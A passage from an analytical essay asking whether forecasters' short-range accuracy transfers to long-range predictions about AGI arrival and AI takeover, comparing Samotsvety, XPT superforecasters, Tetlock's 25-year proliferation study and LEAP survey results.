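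This is a good defence of stating probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that they did not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They objected that nobody can tell whose numbers to trust. Hickman replies that we can judge people by their accuracy on short-run questions about AI. If progress keeps surprising someone, she argues, we should trust them less when they call AI hype, and if Metaculus users are usually right about the pace of progress, they probably understand AI well.

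The two sides nearly agree on this point, since Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasting records on AI milestones as evidence. Such records are the most practical way to learn something about r, but Samotsvety has published almost none.

Accuracy about AI progress would also be better evidence about AGI dates than about takeover. Two people can agree on how fast AI is improving and still disagree about whether it would seek power. Sempere observes that some views about how AI will end yield no short-term predictions that their holders are willing to bet on. Short-term scores may not separate the two camps anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts in the tournament were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

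### Selection, and dissent within the group

Samotsvety's members might also have been unusually worried about AI before they made any forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, and suggest that people who fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting. A shared bias about elections would show up after a few results, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there is so little evidence about extinction from AI that people mostly keep the beliefs they started with.

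Samotsvety's best answer is the separate set of forecasts from the five members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining. They gave takeover a lower probability than the full group's 25%, so selection may explain part of that figure. Selection does not seem to explain the forecast for AGI by 2100, because the five were no more sceptical about it than the full group. Still, all five had chosen to join Samotsvety and take part, and comparing them with their teammates cannot correct for that.

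Sempere (2023) was more concerned about which arguments people hear. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* explains why he distrusts very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into the opposite case. Someone who hears these arguments and thinks the risk is below one in a million will usually work on something else, so the sceptics' best arguments may never get written.

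The essay quotes a Samotsvety discussion that compares this with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith outnumber full-time critics and can sincerely feel that they win most of the arguments. Other members of the group disagreed, and a commenter replied that people had been arguing about AI risk long enough to find the main considerations on both sides. The commenter also said that readers could judge the arguments for themselves, which is true, but readers who do so are no longer relying on Samotsvety's record.

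Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts, and suggested that the group separately estimate the probability that its models were roughly right. Suppose a model gives a 25% risk, the model has a 60% chance of being sound, and the risk would be 5% if it were not. The overall estimate is then 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%, or 17%.

His estimate of doom was around 10%, compared with the group's 25%. The two questions differed slightly, but he was clearly less worried than the group as a whole. He was one of the three people who won the INFER seasons, so the record is as much his as anyone's. He still considered the risk important.

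Doubts about transfer do not always lead to lower estimates. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Dickens (2025) says that on most subjects he believes the combined forecasts on sites such as Metaculus. He could find no combined forecast of existential risk that he trusted, partly because nobody knows whether people who forecast well over short periods can also do so over long ones. He relied instead on his own estimate of a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which he described as poorly thought out. In a comment, Sempere pointed him to Samotsvety's 2022 forecasts.

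Dickens offers no track record to support the 50%. Someone who sets aside Samotsvety's 25% because the group's skill might not carry over to AGI questions has the same reason to doubt an estimate from someone whose skill nobody has measured.

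## Tests of whether short-range skill carries over

A direct test of transfer would score people on short-range questions, collect their long-range forecasts and wait for the answers. Nobody has completed such a test for AGI. The nearest evidence comes from old long-range forecasts about world politics and from recent forecasts about AI that cover only a few years.

### Forecasts over 25 years

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from past forecasts of ten years or more but found that they were often too vague to score. Some are precise enough, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000. But a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 left unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, and definitions of AGI raise the same difficulty.

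The old forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their calibration hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but not if they were 90% sure. Muehlhauser thought Philip Tetlock's research came closest to avoiding these problems, but most forecasts in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project covered only one to six months.

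An older Tetlock project also collected some forecasts over 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group were specialists in nuclear weapons or proliferation.

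One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for a country that went nuclear is higher than one for a country that did not, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 25-year forecasts, the proliferation specialists scored 0.97 and the other forecasters 0.89. On average, the specialists gave Pakistan, North Korea and India a 71% to 75% chance of going nuclear, while the others gave them a little over 50%.

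Specialists on borders had no such advantage. Their average Brier score was 0.097, against 0.092 for non-specialists. Accuracy on borders also fell faster with time, from an AUC of 0.86 at five years to about 0.75 at 25.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by the same researchers to commentators, discusses Daniel Treisman's explanation for the difference, which is that expertise helps most when events have causes regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues also allow that the specialists' success might be a fluke, since specialists will beat generalists on some topics if enough topics are compared.

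The result is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but it comes from an easy case. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing variables to give forecasters a "sporting chance". Between 5% and 25% of the cases had to change over 25 years, so a forecaster could do well by working out which few countries on a list of suspects were the likeliest. AGI offers no such list, and its date depends on the speed of a technology that changes quickly. The AUC also rewards only the ranking of forecasts. Someone who halved all their probabilities would keep the same AUC, but a reader of Samotsvety's forecasts needs the level to be right. (Both groups' proliferation forecasts were in fact well calibrated.)

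The specialists led by 0.98 to 0.93 at five years and by more at 25, as one would expect if skill carried over. However, the five-year scores depend on a single event, Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, which also count towards the 10- and 25-year scores, so the short- and long-range scores partly measure the same success.

The study also grouped people by their knowledge of the subject rather than by their past forecasting accuracy, so it doesn't show how well a tournament record predicts long-range accuracy. Samotsvety's members were mostly generalists who were well read on AI. If AI resembles nuclear proliferation, the study is a reason to prefer forecasters who know more about AI, whether or not they have won tournaments.

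### AI forecasts that have come due

Good short-range forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Forecasters in a follow-up contest for 2023 also predicted too little progress, and AI experts predicted even less.

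Lifland made the same mistake. He wrote in July 2022 that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". This is one of the few published results for a member's forecasts of AI capabilities, and it is poor. It also means that the group's high AGI forecasts did not come from a habit of overestimating AI progress, at least on Lifland's part.

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, provides a larger set of results. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Those 38 questions covered four AI benchmarks, counting the International Mathematical Olympiad as one. The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.

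| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these benchmarks, although they too were surprised. Across all the questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups, especially the experts, were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. A superforecaster's general accuracy was therefore a poor guide to their accuracy on AI benchmarks, even over three years.

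Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports Samotsvety's practice of pooling forecasts. However, the medians still did not beat the trend rule.

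The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their beliefs about various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so people with good scores were about as likely as those with poor scores to think the risks were high.

This result concerns participants' beliefs about the long run, not the accuracy of those beliefs, so it does not prove that short-range skill fails to carry over. In a group of four, for example, two participants might be accurate in the short run and two not, with one of each pair putting some risk at 1% and the other at 20%. Short-run accuracy and belief would be uncorrelated, but the data would not show who is right about 2100. Measuring transfer would require the long-run outcomes. Even a real link would be hard to see, because many participants had similar short-run scores and 38 questions measure skill only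 roughly.

Asking only the tournament's most accurate short-run forecasters about AI risk would produce much the same range of answers as asking the other participants.

### Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters

Comparing Samotsvety with the XPT's superforecasters illustrates the same problem. Both groups earned their reputations through short-range accuracy, and they made the forecasts compared here within a few months of each other.

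| Forecast | Samotsvety | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 31% | 1% |
| AGI by 2050 | 63% | 20.5% |
| AGI by 2100 | 81% | 74.8% |
| AI takeover (Samotsvety) or AI catastrophe (XPT) by 2100 | 25% | 2.13% |

The groups nearly agree that AGI will arrive this century, and disagree mainly about when, and how dangerous it will be. Differences in the questions account for some of the gap. Samotsvety's AGI figures use an adversarial Turing test, while the XPT's question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. An AI takeover could kill fewer people than that, and people could also cause such a catastrophe by using AI themselves, with no takeover. Samotsvety's takeover forecast also assumes that no other catastrophe comes first.

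The XPT's superforecasters still expected AGI later than Samotsvety did when the questions were more closely matched. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's timeline forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a follow-up survey that used almost the same economic definition of AGI as Samotsvety's 2022 round. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of such AGI by 2070, while Samotsvety had given 32% within 20 years. On another XPT question, which required a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three further tests, the superforecasters' median date was 2060. Samotsvety's 2023 round required only the Turing test, and its mean date was 2041.

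In the survey, the superforecasters' answers also depended heavily on the question. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, even though that allows twenty more years. Either they thought Bostrom would be easily satisfied or they had no firm view. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no reward for accuracy.

Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters both have good short-range records, so a reader needs some other reason to trust one group over the other. The XPT had more people, though only about 30 superforecasters answered the AGI question. It lasted four months and rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts and for writing persuasive arguments. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. That may be because most participants thought the risk was low, so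 anyone who shared that view could predict well by assuming that others agreed.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither specialists nor superforecasters in the XPT changed the other group's views much in four months of discussion. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. Karger and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with people seeking evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of events proving them wrong.

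The case for preferring Samotsvety to the XPT superforecasters is mainly that its members know more about AI. 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about growth in the computing power used to train AI had already proved wrong. Their low forecasts for AI benchmarks also support this argument. But Samotsvety published no forecasts on those questions, so its members might have done no better.

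80,000 Hours also points out that the XPT's forecasts came before ChatGPT, which appeared a month after the tournament closed. The timing probably explains less than it seems to, because Samotsvety also made its 25% takeover forecast before ChatGPT, and the superforecasters gave their 13% in a survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023.

### Newer forecasts and results

Lifland has since published a series of AGI estimates with the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving: 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by November 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)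 moved the estimate about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2033.

Lifland's estimate thus moved by more than 25 years in five years. Good forecasters update on new evidence, and Lifland attributes several of the moves to faster progress than he had expected. But he attributes one, in mid-2024, at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had leaned towards later dates, on the general assumption that people interested in AI safety are biased towards early ones. That was a sensible adjustment, but he now thinks the date it helped produce was much too late.

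*AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland co-wrote in April 2025, made concrete predictions about the following years. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. This is a fairly good result for sixteen months of fast change, and it is more relevant to AGI than most of the questions Lifland answered on INFER. But the forecasters graded themselves, the figure depends on which measures they include, and most of the team did not come from Samotsvety. The scenario's largest error was its prediction of how much the public would care about AI.

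Short-range forecasting results may not help much with AGI dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people's forecasts for that year. The median forecast was close on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and a test of machine learning research (1.1 against 1.13). It was far too low on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion).

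People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can predict benchmark scores accurately and still expect AGI to be decades away, because they think benchmarks are weak evidence of whether AI can do real jobs. Epoch AI describes this view of benchmarks as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Ajeya Cotra's third-place finish does support Lifland's judgment of people, since he had ranked her views on AI risk above Samotsvety's without citing a tournament record.

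The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was whether most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

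The median superforecaster gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving and, if it did, expected it in 2047. Experts also gave 80%, with a date of 2050. For the superforecasters, an 80% chance of AGI and even odds that it would come by 2047 if it came at all imply roughly a 40% chance by that year. That is about midway between the 20.5% that the XPT's superforecasters gave for 2050 and Samotsvety's 63%. The panels and definitions differ, so the rise since the XPT doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind. But the results suggest that people skilled at short-range forecasting no longer give later AGI dates than experts do, as they did in the XPT.

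LEAP's forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. The same round asked them how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours and the median expert said 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

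LEAP's results suggest that part of the disagreement about catastrophe is about how fast AI will progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe before 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The XPT's superforecasters, who expected slow progress, had given about 2% for an event of the same size. Someone who expected AGI as early as Samotsvety did could therefore accept much of the experts' reasoning and reach a much higher probability than the superforecasters.

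### What the 2030 forecasts can settle

Samotsvety's earliest AGI forecast can be checked soon, but it will be a weak test if AGI doesn't arrive. The eight members who answered in 2023 gave AGI an average 10% chance by 2026. If 2026 ends without AGI, that would barely count against them, since they had given that outcome a 90% chance. Someone who had been certain of it would have assigned it only about 1.1 times the probability they did (1 versus 0.9).

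The forecasts for 2030 differ more: Samotsvety gave 31% and the XPT's superforecasters gave 1%. Suppose both referred to the same event. If AGI arrives by then, Samotsvety will have given that outcome 31 times the probability the superforecasters did. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.4 times the probability Samotsvety did (99% against 69%).

A reader might start out thinking that Samotsvety's forecast and the superforecasters' are equally likely to be the better one. If AGI arrives by 2030, they should be about 97% confident that Samotsvety's is better, and if it doesn't, they should still give Samotsvety's a 41% chance. Nine independent results like the second would be needed to favour the superforecasters by more than 20 to 1, and there is only one AGI question for 2030.

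Even this result could be ambiguous, because the groups define AGI differently. An AI might pass the adversarial Turing test before 2030 without Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, and each group could then say it had been right.

If AGI arrives early, that would be strong evidence for Samotsvety's AGI forecast over the superforecasters', but weak evidence about transfer, because the superforecasters were also chosen for short-range accuracy. The rest of the XPT's 2030 questions should be a better test of transfer. They cover AI spending, employment, climate and nuclear weapons, and the same people already have scores on the questions that resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the two sets, which would show how well accuracy over about three years predicts accuracy over about eight.
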